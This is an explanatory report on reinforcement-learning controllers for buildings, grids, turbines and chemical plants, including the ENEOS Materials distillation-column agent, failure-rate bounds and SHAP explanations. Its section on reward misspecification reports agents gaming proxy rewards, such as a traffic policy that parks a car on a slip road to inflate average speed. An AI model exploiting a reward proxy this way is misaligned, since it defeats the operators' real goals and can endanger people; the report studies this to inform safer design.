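# Learned controllers in physical infrastructure: the black-box concern, and what interpretability and formal verification can guarantee

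## What operators fear from a controller trained on reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error, guided only by a numerical score called the reward. Engineers use it on physical equipment, or on simulations of it, such as cooling plant in commercial buildings, cars in motorway traffic, wind turbines and power grids. Training usually produces a neural network, a large collection of numbers that turns measurements into commands. The network is a black box because anyone can record its inputs and outputs, but nobody can read the reasons for a command from its numbers. This matters most to the operator, meaning the person or company responsible for running a plant or infrastructure network safely.

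### How an agent learns

The agent is the program that learns. At every step it receives the state of the plant (temperatures, flows, valve positions, perhaps a weather forecast) and outputs an action, such as a new compressor speed. The plant responds, and a formula the designers wrote converts the outcome into one number, the reward. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as the algorithm can.

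*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) has a typical formula, for heating and cooling eight zones:

reward = −ω · λ_E · P − (1 − ω) · λ_T · Σ c(T_i)

P is the equipment's power draw, and c(T_i) is how many degrees zone i is outside the range 20 to 26 °C. A room at 19 °C adds a penalty of one degree, and a room at 23 °C adds none. The two λ constants put power and degrees on a comparable scale, and ω, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of energy relative to comfort. The reward leaves out humidity and draughts because the testbed has no sensors for them.

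An action can help or harm the plant much later, so the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same reward now. Plants are also partly random, so the agent maximises the expected sum, which is the average over all possible outcomes, and much of what operators dislike about RL follows from this averaging.

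Learning this way takes a lot of experience, including many bad actions that no operator would allow on live equipment. Most agents therefore train in a simulator, and they never learn about anything it leaves out. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues ran each of their heat-pump agents for 1.2 million steps of 15 minutes, or about 34 years of heating one house. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (2024), Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues prepared for a field test with 100 cars on a motorway by replaying the recorded speeds of a real car in software. They put a simulated automated car behind it, followed by 24 simulated human drivers.

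### Where the agent sits in a plant

A plant already has several layers of control before a learned controller is added. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes these layers for heating and ventilation, and factories have much the same ones. Sensors, valves and fans form the bottom layer. The next layer consists of feedback loops, each of which compares a measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and adjusts one device to close the gap. The usual loop is a PID controller, whose correction is the sum of three terms, proportional to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and the rate at which the error is changing. Its behaviour depends on three numbers that an engineer can look up. A supervisory layer chooses the setpoints, either by fixed rules or by model predictive control, which uses a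 mathematical model of the plant to plan some hours ahead.

Safety equipment is partly separate from the controllers. Alarms alert an operator when a measurement leaves its permitted range. Interlocks are hard-wired or separately programmed devices that act regardless of the controller's output, for instance by stopping a compressor when its oil pressure drops. Engineers call such an automatic shutdown a trip. Operators monitor the whole system and can switch a control loop to manual.

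Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues find four ways that designers attach an RL agent to a control system. The agent can tune the three gains of a PID loop, replace the loop, work with model predictive control, or choose setpoints and schedules. The choice determines how much damage a bad action can do. An agent that replaces the loop drives the valve itself, while one that chooses setpoints only changes the target, and the existing loop still drives the valve. For plants that engineers understand well, *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends having the agent choose setpoints, because proven controllers then keep the plant stable. Live trials on the cooling systems of two commercial sites followed this approach and saved 13% and 9% of energy, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

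This arrangement reduces the danger but does not remove it. The controller can still choose a setpoint at the edge of the safe range, interlocks protect only against hazards that somebody foresaw, and a trip is itself expensive.

### A good average and a rare disaster

Suppose that some setting saves 1 unit of money an hour, and that in any hour it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a trip that costs 20,000 units. The expected gain per hour is

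1 − (20,000 / 100,000) = 0.8 units.

The expected reward is 0.8 units per hour, so the agent chooses the setting every hour. Discounting doesn't change this, because the discounted total, 0.8 / (1 − γ), is positive for any discount factor γ below 1. But over the 8,760 hours in a year, the chance of at least one trip is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^8760, or about 8%, and over ten years it is about 58%. The operator gains 8,760 units in a year without a trip and loses 11,240 units in a year with one trip.

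The agent is working correctly, since it gives a trip the weight set in the reward. The operator may still reject the setting, because a trip could injure someone or bring in the regulator, and because the 20,000 units is somebody's estimate. If a trip actually costs more than 100,000 units, the setting also loses money on average. The calculation assumes that the agent has the correct probability of a trip. An agent that learns from one year of operation has a 92% chance of never seeing one, in which case the setting appears to gain 1 unit an hour at no risk.

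People who are good at risky tasks often accept a lower average result to avoid a very bad one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes an agent for the board game Diplomacy that opened as Germany with a navy and left its western border nearly bare. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, suspected that copying the agent would raise his own average, but he disliked the idea because it could ruin a game he would otherwise do well in. The collection's general lesson is that RL favours high expected reward and leaves little margin for bad outcomes, whereas people give more weight to the worst case. A board game is weak evidence about a refinery, but the arithmetic above does not depend on this example.

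Forbidding the bad outcome instead of penalizing it is the obvious remedy, but it is hard in practice. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that in chemical process control even the methods built for hard limits mostly handle them as penalties in the reward. Liebeskind and colleagues tried a stricter technique, which raises the penalty automatically for as long as the agent's estimated violations exceed the permitted amount. This constrains the expected total of violations, not every single step, so it too limits violations only on average. In their simulated house, the size of the penalty mattered more than the choice of algorithm. At the largest penalty on their scale, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use, while switching between penalty and hard limit changed energy use by 7 to 33%. Yet designers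 mostly set the penalty by trial and error. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward formulas with weights chosen this way.

### When the reward leaves something out

Rare disasters are a problem even with a correct reward. Operators also worry that the reward omits something that matters, that the plant will enter a state unlike anything in training, that nobody will be able to diagnose a strange action in time, and that people will lose the skill to take over. Operators at a Japanese chemical plant felt some of this unease about an agent controlling a distillation column. Governments now warn infrastructure companies about AI that nobody can explain.

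Researchers call a reward misspecified when it omits something the operator cares about, and they call it reward hacking when an agent exploits the omission. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reward hacking as a practical daily issue and gives the example of a network controller that raises throughput by breaking its limits on delay.

In the classic infrastructure experiment, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) simulated cars joining a motorway from a slip road, with an RL policy controlling some of them. The true aim was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for the average speed of all cars, which sounds like the same thing. Small neural networks learned to merge, slowing the other traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. The cars on the motorway, which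 were far more numerous, no longer had to brake, so average speed rose. The average commute got much worse because the stopped car never arrived. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) used the same scenario and describes the same behaviour, with more cars stuck behind the stationary one.

Pan and colleagues deliberately introduced these flaws. Of nine faulty rewards across four simulated tasks, five led to policies that did badly on the true aim. In four of those five, performance on the true aim dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size. This is troubling for an operator because tests on a smaller version of the controller would have found nothing wrong, and the faulty reward kept rising.

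Power grids offer many chances for the same mistake, because nobody can write "keep the lights on at reasonable cost" as a formula without choosing stand-ins. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of agents that reroute power by switching connections, lists the spare capacity on the lines and the energy lost in them as common stand-ins, and reports that some authors do not document their reward at all. The reward in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, 2025) adds up three terms: a constant for every five-minute step that the grid survives, a term for line loading, and a term for the cost of changing generators' output. It has no separate penalty for a blackout, so the agent loses only the rewards it would have collected afterwards. Mostly negative rewards could be worse. *Graph-Enhanced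 Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns that if most steps earn a negative reward, an agent might learn to crash the grid early to stop the losses from piling up.

A controller can increase wear on equipment when its reward doesn't account for that wear, as a recent wind power study shows. Turning a turbine slightly away from the wind deflects its wake, the slow and turbulent air behind it, and can spare the turbines downstream. In *Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do this on a simulated row of three turbines. Agents rewarded only for power produced more of it than the standard controller, but they also increased the fatigue load at the blade roots of a downstream turbine, which shortens its life. The researchers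 then added a penalty for fatigue above a chosen limit, which largely worked with limits 20% and 30% above the standard controller's level. But the penalty is also a stand-in, because it relies on a second neural network's estimate of fatigue, which Åstrand and colleagues describe as a guide for behaviour and not an accurate measurement. They also cut off the total reward at −10 to keep training stable, so the agent receives the same reward for any outcome that would otherwise score below −10.

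### When the plant leaves the conditions of training

In the wind study, the strictest agents exceeded their 10% limit on fatigue load when tested on a wind record outside the pool of 60 artificial records used in training. Åstrand and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned to operate right at the limit, where a slightly different wind is enough to push them over it. The result comes from one set of agents on one record of 3,000 seconds, and the researchers ask for more tests. But it is a clear example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a policy trained on and those it meets in use, and it occurred even though the new wind came from the same kind of generator as the old.

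Conditions on real networks drift much further. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, a group of researchers and staff of European grid, rail and air-traffic companies, mention ageing equipment, growing demand, storms, strikes and the Olympics. A PID loop can also behave badly in unusual conditions, but an engineer can calculate how. A neural network outputs a command for any input, and an ordinary policy does not flag unfamiliar ones. Marzari and colleagues add that even small changes to a familiar input can cause a network to take an unsafe action.

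### Strange actions and the people who must deal with them

A person can in principle step in when an agent does something odd, but there may be little time to do so. Grid operators work with what Mussi and colleagues call the Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 15 minutes and rerouting the power takes 10, the operator has 5 minutes to decide. A wrong decision can cause cascading failures, because the power from a lost line shifts to neighbouring lines.

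An operator may have only five minutes to work out whether a controller's unexpected action is a fault or a good idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against a champion that broke with convention, and commentators wondered whether the person placing the stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that he and his colleagues in London, who had built the program, spent the next hour or two unsure where the game was going and debating what the plan could be. The move turned out to be excellent, but an operator who sees a similarly unexpected action in a control room has to respond before knowing whether it is a good one. Vouros (2023) writes in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* that operators must be able to judge when to trust an agent and when to take control.

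The last worry is that engineers will gradually lose their skills over the years. Grid engineers now explore remedies by hand and check them in simulation, a process that Mussi and colleagues say depends on experience. If an agent handles routine congestion, engineers get less of that experience but are still left with the hard cases. Mussi and colleagues list preserving human skills as a requirement for such systems, but they do not measure any loss of skill, so the fear is plausible but not established for RL agents in control rooms.

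### Understanding, testing and proving

An operator who wants reassurance can ask for three different things, and people often mix them up.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what determines a controller's actions. It helps an operator work out why the controller took an action and, if the understanding is good, what it would do if the pressure were higher. Vouros distinguishes what an explanation contains from how it is presented to the operator, and insists that it use the operator's own concepts, since a page of network weights is accurate but doesn't help them. An explanation helps with diagnosis and can expose a bad reward, but it doesn't limit what the controller may do in the future.

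Testing shows how a controller behaved in the cases tried. It requires no insight into the network and is good at finding common faults, but rare faults are much harder to rule out. To be 95% confident, from trouble-free running alone, that the hourly chance of a trip is below 1 in 100,000, an operator needs about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without one. A simulator can run through those hours quickly, but the result then applies to the simulated plant and may not hold for the real one.

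Formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input or state in a stated range. For example, a property might be that the policy never opens the inlet valve beyond a fifth when the tank is more than 90% full. A proof covers all of the infinitely many levels between 90% and 100%, while testing covers only a sample. Marzari and colleagues point out two obstacles to verification. A designer has to write each property by hand, which may not be feasible for complex tasks, and checking a neural network is an NP-complete problem, meaning that the computing time of every known method can explode as networks grow.

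A proof also covers only the property that somebody thought to specify. Pan and colleagues' larger networks kept average speed high by keeping a car waiting on the slip road instead of merging it. That policy would pass a proof that the car never runs into the one in front, but an engineer who understood how it kept speed high would have rejected it at once.

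## A reinforcement-learning agent running a distillation column in Japan

Since 2022 a reinforcement-learning (RL) agent has controlled two valves at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials was part of the chemical company JSR until April 2022. The agent came from Yokogawa, an automation company that also makes CENTUM, the plant's distributed control system (DCS). A DCS is the network of computers that runs a plant's control loops and displays them to operators. Most accounts come from Yokogawa or its customer, and both have reasons to present the case well.

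### Two valves that nobody could automate

The valves belong to a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so product quality suffers if the liquid level in the column fluctuates. The column gets its heat partly from free waste heat and partly from steam, which costs money. Rain or snow can change the air temperature suddenly and upset the heat balance.

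Operators used to adjust the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall trying to automate the job with the DCS and with advanced process control, which uses a predictive model to set targets for PID loops. Both attempts failed. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that the company went looking for a problem like this and didn't want to replace conventional control where it worked.

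The agent took over the valves themselves, which is riskier than choosing setpoints for a conventional loop.

### How the algorithm learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It grew out of a method for training robots with many moving parts, as Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan explains in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025).

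Dynamic policy programming is the learning rule. The agent keeps a score P(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and it chooses high-scoring actions more often. In the basic form of the rule, it corrects the score after trying an action:

new P(s, a) = P(s, a) + r + γ · P̄(s′) − P̄(s)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor. P̄ is the average score of the actions available in a state, weighted towards those with higher scores. An action's score rises if the reward plus the discounted average for the new state exceeds the average for the old state. Because the agent adds a correction to the old score instead of overwriting it, random errors from different trials partly cancel out.

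The kernel is a formula for how similar two states are. It lets the agent score an action in an unfamiliar state from what it learned in similar ones. "Factorial" means that the algorithm scores each valve's settings separately instead of scoring every combination. If each valve has 11 possible settings, two valves have 121 combinations and ten valves have about 26 billion, but scoring the ten valves separately takes only 110 scores per state.

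*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) tests a related algorithm that uses a faster approximation of the kernel. On a commercial simulator of a chemical plant, the algorithm learned a stable policy without being given a model of the process. According to the paper, the learning rule keeps learning stable when samples are scarce.

Fast learning is also Yokogawa's main selling point. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues (2025), who all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, write in *Smart control, real impact* that FKDPP achieved stable control of simulated distillation within about 30 learning iterations. One iteration can include many decisions, so this figure can't be compared with the 1.2 million steps that Liebeskind and colleagues needed for each heat-pump agent. It also excludes preparation time. *Alleviating parameter-tuning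 burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a later paper from the Nara group, notes that much of the time needed to get an RL algorithm working goes into trial and error over its settings. Gopalakrishnan estimates that a whole deployment takes one to two years.

The policy in the published versions isn't readable, even though it uses kernels instead of a deep neural network. Each valve setting comes from a weighted sum of similarities to earlier states, so an engineer can't tell how the controller will behave by looking at three numbers, as they can with a PID loop.

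Yokogawa (2023) announced the agent's formal adoption and quotes Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor who helped develop FKDPP, calling the reward function the key to the method. The announcement doesn't give the function's formula. Gopalakrishnan says designers set boundaries for the controlled quantities and code in a penalty that grows as the agent gets further from the desired outcome. Because a penalty can't stop the agent from crossing a boundary, the firm limits had to come from outside the agent.

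### Handing over the valves in stages

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. The team built a simulator of the column and trained the agent in it.

Engineers then checked the trained model against records of past operation and live data. According to Yokogawa (2022), the announcement of the field test, they asked whether control was stable, what the agent did when problems occurred, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Past records are only a partial test because they show how the column responded to the operators' valve settings, not the agent's.

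Control Global reports that the team sent the model back for more training if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. The engineers judged the agent's actions against their own knowledge of the process, and nothing in the account suggests that they examined the policy's internal workings. Their review could stop a strange model before it reached the column, but it couldn't show what an accepted model would do in situations they hadn't examined. It may also have removed good ideas that the engineers didn't recognise. Control Global gives no example of a rejected model, so it is hard to know how often the review stopped strange models or removed good ideas.

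For the next six months the agent only made recommendations, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS, much as Google's engineers did with an early version of their cooling agent. At the old pace of 96 rounds a day, they would have had about 17,500 rounds to review. Sakura says this long period reduced the risk and helped operators understand and trust the model. But the column received only the settings that operators had accepted, so this stage couldn't show what would happen without their review.

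The agent took direct control in January 2022. Fixed rules limited what it could do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Operators could switch the agent off at any time.

### What the companies report

From 17 January to 21 February 2022 the agent ran the column for 840 hours without a manual takeover, and all of the product met its specification. Yokogawa reports that in a later trial, which lasted about a year, the agent handled outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C and used 40% less steam than manual control.

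According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, the 40% reduction is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be less than the column's total. Donepudi and colleagues apply the same percentage to the column's total steam consumption. The comparison is also with people adjusting valves by hand, so it doesn't show that RL beats every other automatic method.

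ENEOS Materials formally adopted the agent in March 2023. Sakura said in 2026 that the agent had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without model-related problems. Plant staff say it works within 5% of the target level and would like to reduce that to about 2%.

### Telephone calls from the control room

During the 35-day run, operators called a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the agent. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The calls came after the engineers' review and six months in which staff entered the agent's recommendations by hand.

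The calls show that a controller can satisfy the engineers who review it and still surprise the people on shift. Operators at Yokkaichi who were unsure whether to trust the agent seem to have relied on phone calls and a stop button. Yokogawa listed "explainable operation" among the benefits of FKDPP in its 2022 announcement, but didn't say what explanation an operator receives.

Nobody took over from the agent during the 840 hours, but some operators had considered it, so the absence of takeovers doesn't mean that the agent always looked safe to the people watching. Staff say that operators are now comfortable with the agent and learn from its unusual moves. The agent can also adjust both valves at once, which staff say a person cannot do.

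One of the staff said that if things went wrong, they could simply stop the agent and return to normal DCS operation. But for these two valves, normal operation meant manual work every 15 minutes. After four years of automatic control, fewer operators will have recent practice at it. The companies do not say in their accounts whether ENEOS Materials trains people to keep the skill.

### What a clean record proves

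A member of the plant's staff said the agent was 100% reliable. Four years without a failure put an upper bound on its failure rate but can't show that the rate is zero.

Suppose the agent fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour. The chance of seeing no failures in n hours is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / n, or about 3/n.

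After 840 hours, the bound is 0.0036 failures an hour, or one every 12 days. After four years, or 35,040 hours, it falls to about 0.00009 an hour, or one every 16 months. The true rate may be far lower, but the operating record alone can't show that.

Functional safety engineers work with much lower failure rates. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for safety functions, such as an interlock that shuts a valve. For a function that works continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column of the table applies the 3/n rule to the upper end of each range.

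| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free years needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,200 |

The four-year bound is almost nine times too high even for SIL 1. Ordinary controllers don't need a SIL, so this doesn't mean the agent has failed a test. Under IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industry, designers must not assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for a control system that doesn't meet the standard. Because nobody can wait 342 years, manufacturers of safety equipment also rely on design rules and component analysis.

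The agent's failure rate still matters because it determines how often the interlocks have to work. At the four-year bound, the agent would fail about 0.75 times a year. If every failure is dangerous and the interlock meets SIL 2 for rarely used devices, meaning it fails at most once in 100 demands, an accident would happen at most 0.0075 times a year, or once in about 130 years. The 840-hour record alone is consistent with up to 31 failures a year, and the one-in-100 figure wouldn't apply at that rate because it covers only devices needed at most once a year. The accident estimate also assumes that the agent and the interlock fail independently. If both rely on the same faulty level gauge, the interlock may not help.

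The 3/n rule also requires that the controller stayed the same, and the accounts disagree on whether it did. Yokogawa's customer story describes a new, more stable version of the model that started work in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. But its 2023 announcement reports that the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown, and Donepudi and colleagues write that the agent resumed without retraining. If there was a new version, the 840 hours were run by its predecessor. Excluding them barely changes the four-year figure, but any later revision would restart the count. Staff said in the customer story that they were already building another model.

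The hours must also be representative of future operation. The first run covered only winter weather, while the later record covers every season. An operator can learn little from either about a rare sensor fault that never occurred during them. The plant also stopped for maintenance, so the agent worked for fewer than 35,040 hours in four years.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the companies counted every failure. They defined the category "model-related problems" themselves, and it may leave out cases where a fixed limit blocked a bad action. A single uncounted failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The limits and the operators were also in place throughout, so the record is evidence about the whole system, not the agent alone.

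### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

Yokogawa announced a second large deployment on 29 October 2025, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025). Several FKDPP agents now control the acid gas removal unit at Fadhili, a gas plant owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. In such a unit, a solution of chemicals called amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw gas, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the solution. Hydrogen sulphide is poisonous, so a serious failure could endanger people as well as the product.

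The handover had three phases, each extending the agents' control to more of the unit, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*. Yokogawa again trained the agents in a simulator and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* says engineers also used the simulator to check how the agents handled disturbances and operating limits. None of these accounts mentions a long period when recommendations were entered by hand, as they were at Yokkaichi.

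In their first results, the companies reported using 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, with much less manual intervention. Yokogawa's president said that the results had already exceeded expectations, although a detailed evaluation was still under way. In April 2026, Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power* repeated the figures and still described the evaluation as unfinished. Neither report gives the agents' operating hours or the number of times operators stopped them, so outsiders can't calculate a failure bound like the one for Yokkaichi.

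Such agents may soon become more common. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of CENTUM that includes AI functions as standard, according to its Japanese press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, reports that FKDPP models can now run inside the same controller as the ordinary control loops. Yokogawa's specialists took part in the handover at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, but buyers of a standard function may have less help.

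A hundred agents running for four years would accumulate 3.5 million operating hours, enough to support a SIL 2 failure rate if the agents were identical and none failed. But engineers train each agent on a simulator of its own plant, with its own reward and limits, so failure-free hours on a butadiene column in Japan can't simply count as evidence for an agent at a gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

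## Explaining a compressed-air controller by scoring its inputs

Engineers at Yokkaichi judged their agent by whether its actions made sense to them. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) in Germany went further and used feature attribution, which scores each of an agent's inputs, here measurements, by how much it contributed to the agent's commands. Their agent controls the compressed air supply of a tool factory, but only in simulation.

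### The plant and the agent

The factory has three 30-kilowatt compressors. One runs at a fixed speed, so it is either on or off, and the other two can vary their speed. All three feed tanks and pipes that hold about 5 cubic metres. Pressure there rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds supply. Too much pressure wastes electricity, and too little can stop the tools.

Bezold and colleagues recorded about two weeks of operation at five-second intervals and used the measurements to set up a simulator. The agent receives the pressure, the current output of each compressor, and the demand for the next one, three or five time steps of five seconds each. It then chooses a target for each compressor, which ordinary controllers carry out. The demand "forecast" in the simulator appears to be the actual future demand, which a real plant would have to predict.

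The reward is

reward = −(energy cost + pressure penalty + switching penalty).

The switching penalty applies when the fixed-speed compressor starts and stops more often than its manufacturer allows. The pressure penalty is α · max(0, p / p_ref − 1), where p is the pressure, p_ref is a reference pressure and α is a weight. This penalty is zero whenever the pressure is at or below the reference, so the formula as printed gives the best possible reward, zero, to an agent that leaves every compressor off while the factory runs out of air. The trained agent did keep the pressure up, so its training presumably included some incentive that the formula omits and that an operator would want to know about.

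The researchers tested the agent on recorded factory demand and compared it with the controller installed at the plant. On the one day they show, the agent kept a lower average pressure, stayed within the 8-bar limit and used about 4% less energy. The agent's energy use was simulated, so a simulator error of a few percent could cancel the saving. The researchers leave a longer comparison to later work.

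### How SHAP divides up a decision

The main explanation method in the study is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the controller's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between its present command and its command in a reference state, called the baseline.

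To calculate the scores, SHAP starts with every input at its baseline value. It then switches the inputs to their present values one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the command. The credit can depend on the order of switching, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

Take an invented controller with two inputs, the pressure p in bar and the forecast demand d in cubic metres a minute:

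command = 20 · d · (8.5 − p), as a percentage of full output.

The pressure is now 7.5 bar and the demand is 4, so the command is 20 · 4 · 1 = 80%. The baseline is a normal day shift, with a pressure of 8.0 bar and a demand of 3, which gives a command of 20 · 3 · 0.5 = 30%. The difference to divide between the two inputs is 50 percentage points.

If pressure switches first, the command rises from 30% to 60%, and demand then takes it to 80%. Pressure gets 30 points and demand gets 20. If demand switches first, the command rises only to 40%, and pressure adds the remaining 40 points. On average, pressure scores 35 and demand scores 15.

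The second row of the table repeats the calculation with a quiet night as the baseline.

| Baseline | Command at baseline | After switching only pressure | After switching only demand | Pressure's score | Demand's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day: 8.0 bar, demand 3 | 30% | 60% | 40% | +35 | +15 |
| Night: 7.4 bar, demand 1 | 22% | 20% | 88% | −5 | +63 |

Both rows have the same controller, present state and command. Pressure is the main reason for the high command in the first row but slightly lowers it in the second. Both results are correct, because one explains why the command is higher than on a day shift and the other explains why it is higher than at night.

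Neither score is a good guide to what the controller would do next. If the pressure fell by another 0.1 bar, the command would rise by 8 points to 88%, whichever baseline the analyst chose. Someone who saw only the score of −5 might expect the command to fall.

For n inputs, the general formula is

score of input i = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

S runs through every set of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the command when the inputs in S have their present values and the rest have baseline values. The compressor agent with a three-step forecast has seven inputs, which can be ordered in 5,040 ways but form only 128 different sets. Models with hundreds of inputs need approximations.

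Analysts usually use many baseline states. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that each input's score is then the average of its scores against the individual baselines. If the day and night baselines count equally in the example, pressure scores 15 and demand scores 39. Bezold and colleagues used 1,024 randomly sampled states, so their scores depend partly on how they drew that sample.

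Switching inputs separately can also create states that never occur, such as demand that jumps from nothing to full and back within ten seconds. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) warn in *ReShap* that unrealistic states can make the scores unreliable. The original definition of SHAP avoids them by averaging only over states that fit the inputs already switched. But this requires an estimate of how the inputs vary together, so analysts often treat the inputs as independent instead. Sarpong and Commey (2026) compare many such choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They want researchers to report the assumptions along with the scores.

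### What the scores showed about the compressor agent

Bezold and colleagues began with a more direct method: they held the pressure fixed, raised the demand forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor, and recorded the agent's commands. At the lower pressures, the commands rose with forecast demand, smoothly with one compressor and in steps with three, as the agent switched on more compressors. The five pressures they used were between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, so the tests barely covered the range below the 8-bar limit, where the plant is supposed to run.

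They also measured how strongly the command responds to a tiny change in each input and averaged the result over 800 random states. Pressure had the largest effect in every version of the agent, and the first forecast value usually came next.

SHAP scores for 120 random states mostly gave the same ranking. Low pressure and forecasts of high demand pushed the commands up, while high pressure pushed them down. Nine hand-picked states, which combined minimum, normal and maximum pressure with three levels of demand, followed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the policy is physically plausible and prepares for future demand, though its forecast extends at most 25 seconds ahead.

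A few of their results fit this account less well. In the version with three compressors and a three-step forecast, SHAP ranks the present output of compressor 1 above the first forecast value, but the small-change analysis ranks it below. Pressure's score stayed positive throughout a simulated pressure sweep but was strongly negative at maximum pressure in the hand-picked states, perhaps because the sweep covered a lower range. Having the fixed-speed compressor off tended to lower the total command, which the researchers call counterintuitive and explain only tentatively.

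The SHAP scores also measure each input's effect on the sum of the commands to all the compressors. If an input only makes the agent move load from one compressor to another, the sum stays the same and the input scores zero. This could be one reason the compressors' current outputs score low, which Bezold and colleagues don't explain. The scores don't cover the network's memory of earlier inputs either.

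One comparison in the study suggests that the scores can help engineers spot a poorly trained agent. After only five rounds of training, the agent's highest-scoring input was the output of compressor 1, ahead of even the pressure. An engineer who saw that ranking would have good reason to suspect the agent, although the researchers take it as a warning that scores mean little until an agent is competent. Compressor 1's output still scored unexpectedly high for the fully trained agent in the same version, so that agent may deserve a closer look as well.

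### Two other energy controllers

SHAP gave similar results for an agent controlling the central cooling system of a metal-processing plant. In *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, Stobert, Lademann and colleagues report that the agent cut energy costs by 29% in training and 15.7% on a year of unseen data, compared with fixed rules. Temperatures inside the system dominated the agent's decisions, while electricity prices and the weather mattered little.

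The low scores for price and weather are surprising, because the agent is supposed to save money and prefers free cooling, which works only in favourable outdoor conditions. Perhaps the internal temperatures already reflect the weather. The low score for price could mean that the system can shift little of its work to cheaper hours, or that the agent missed a chance to do so. An engineer would have to change the price in a simulation to find out.

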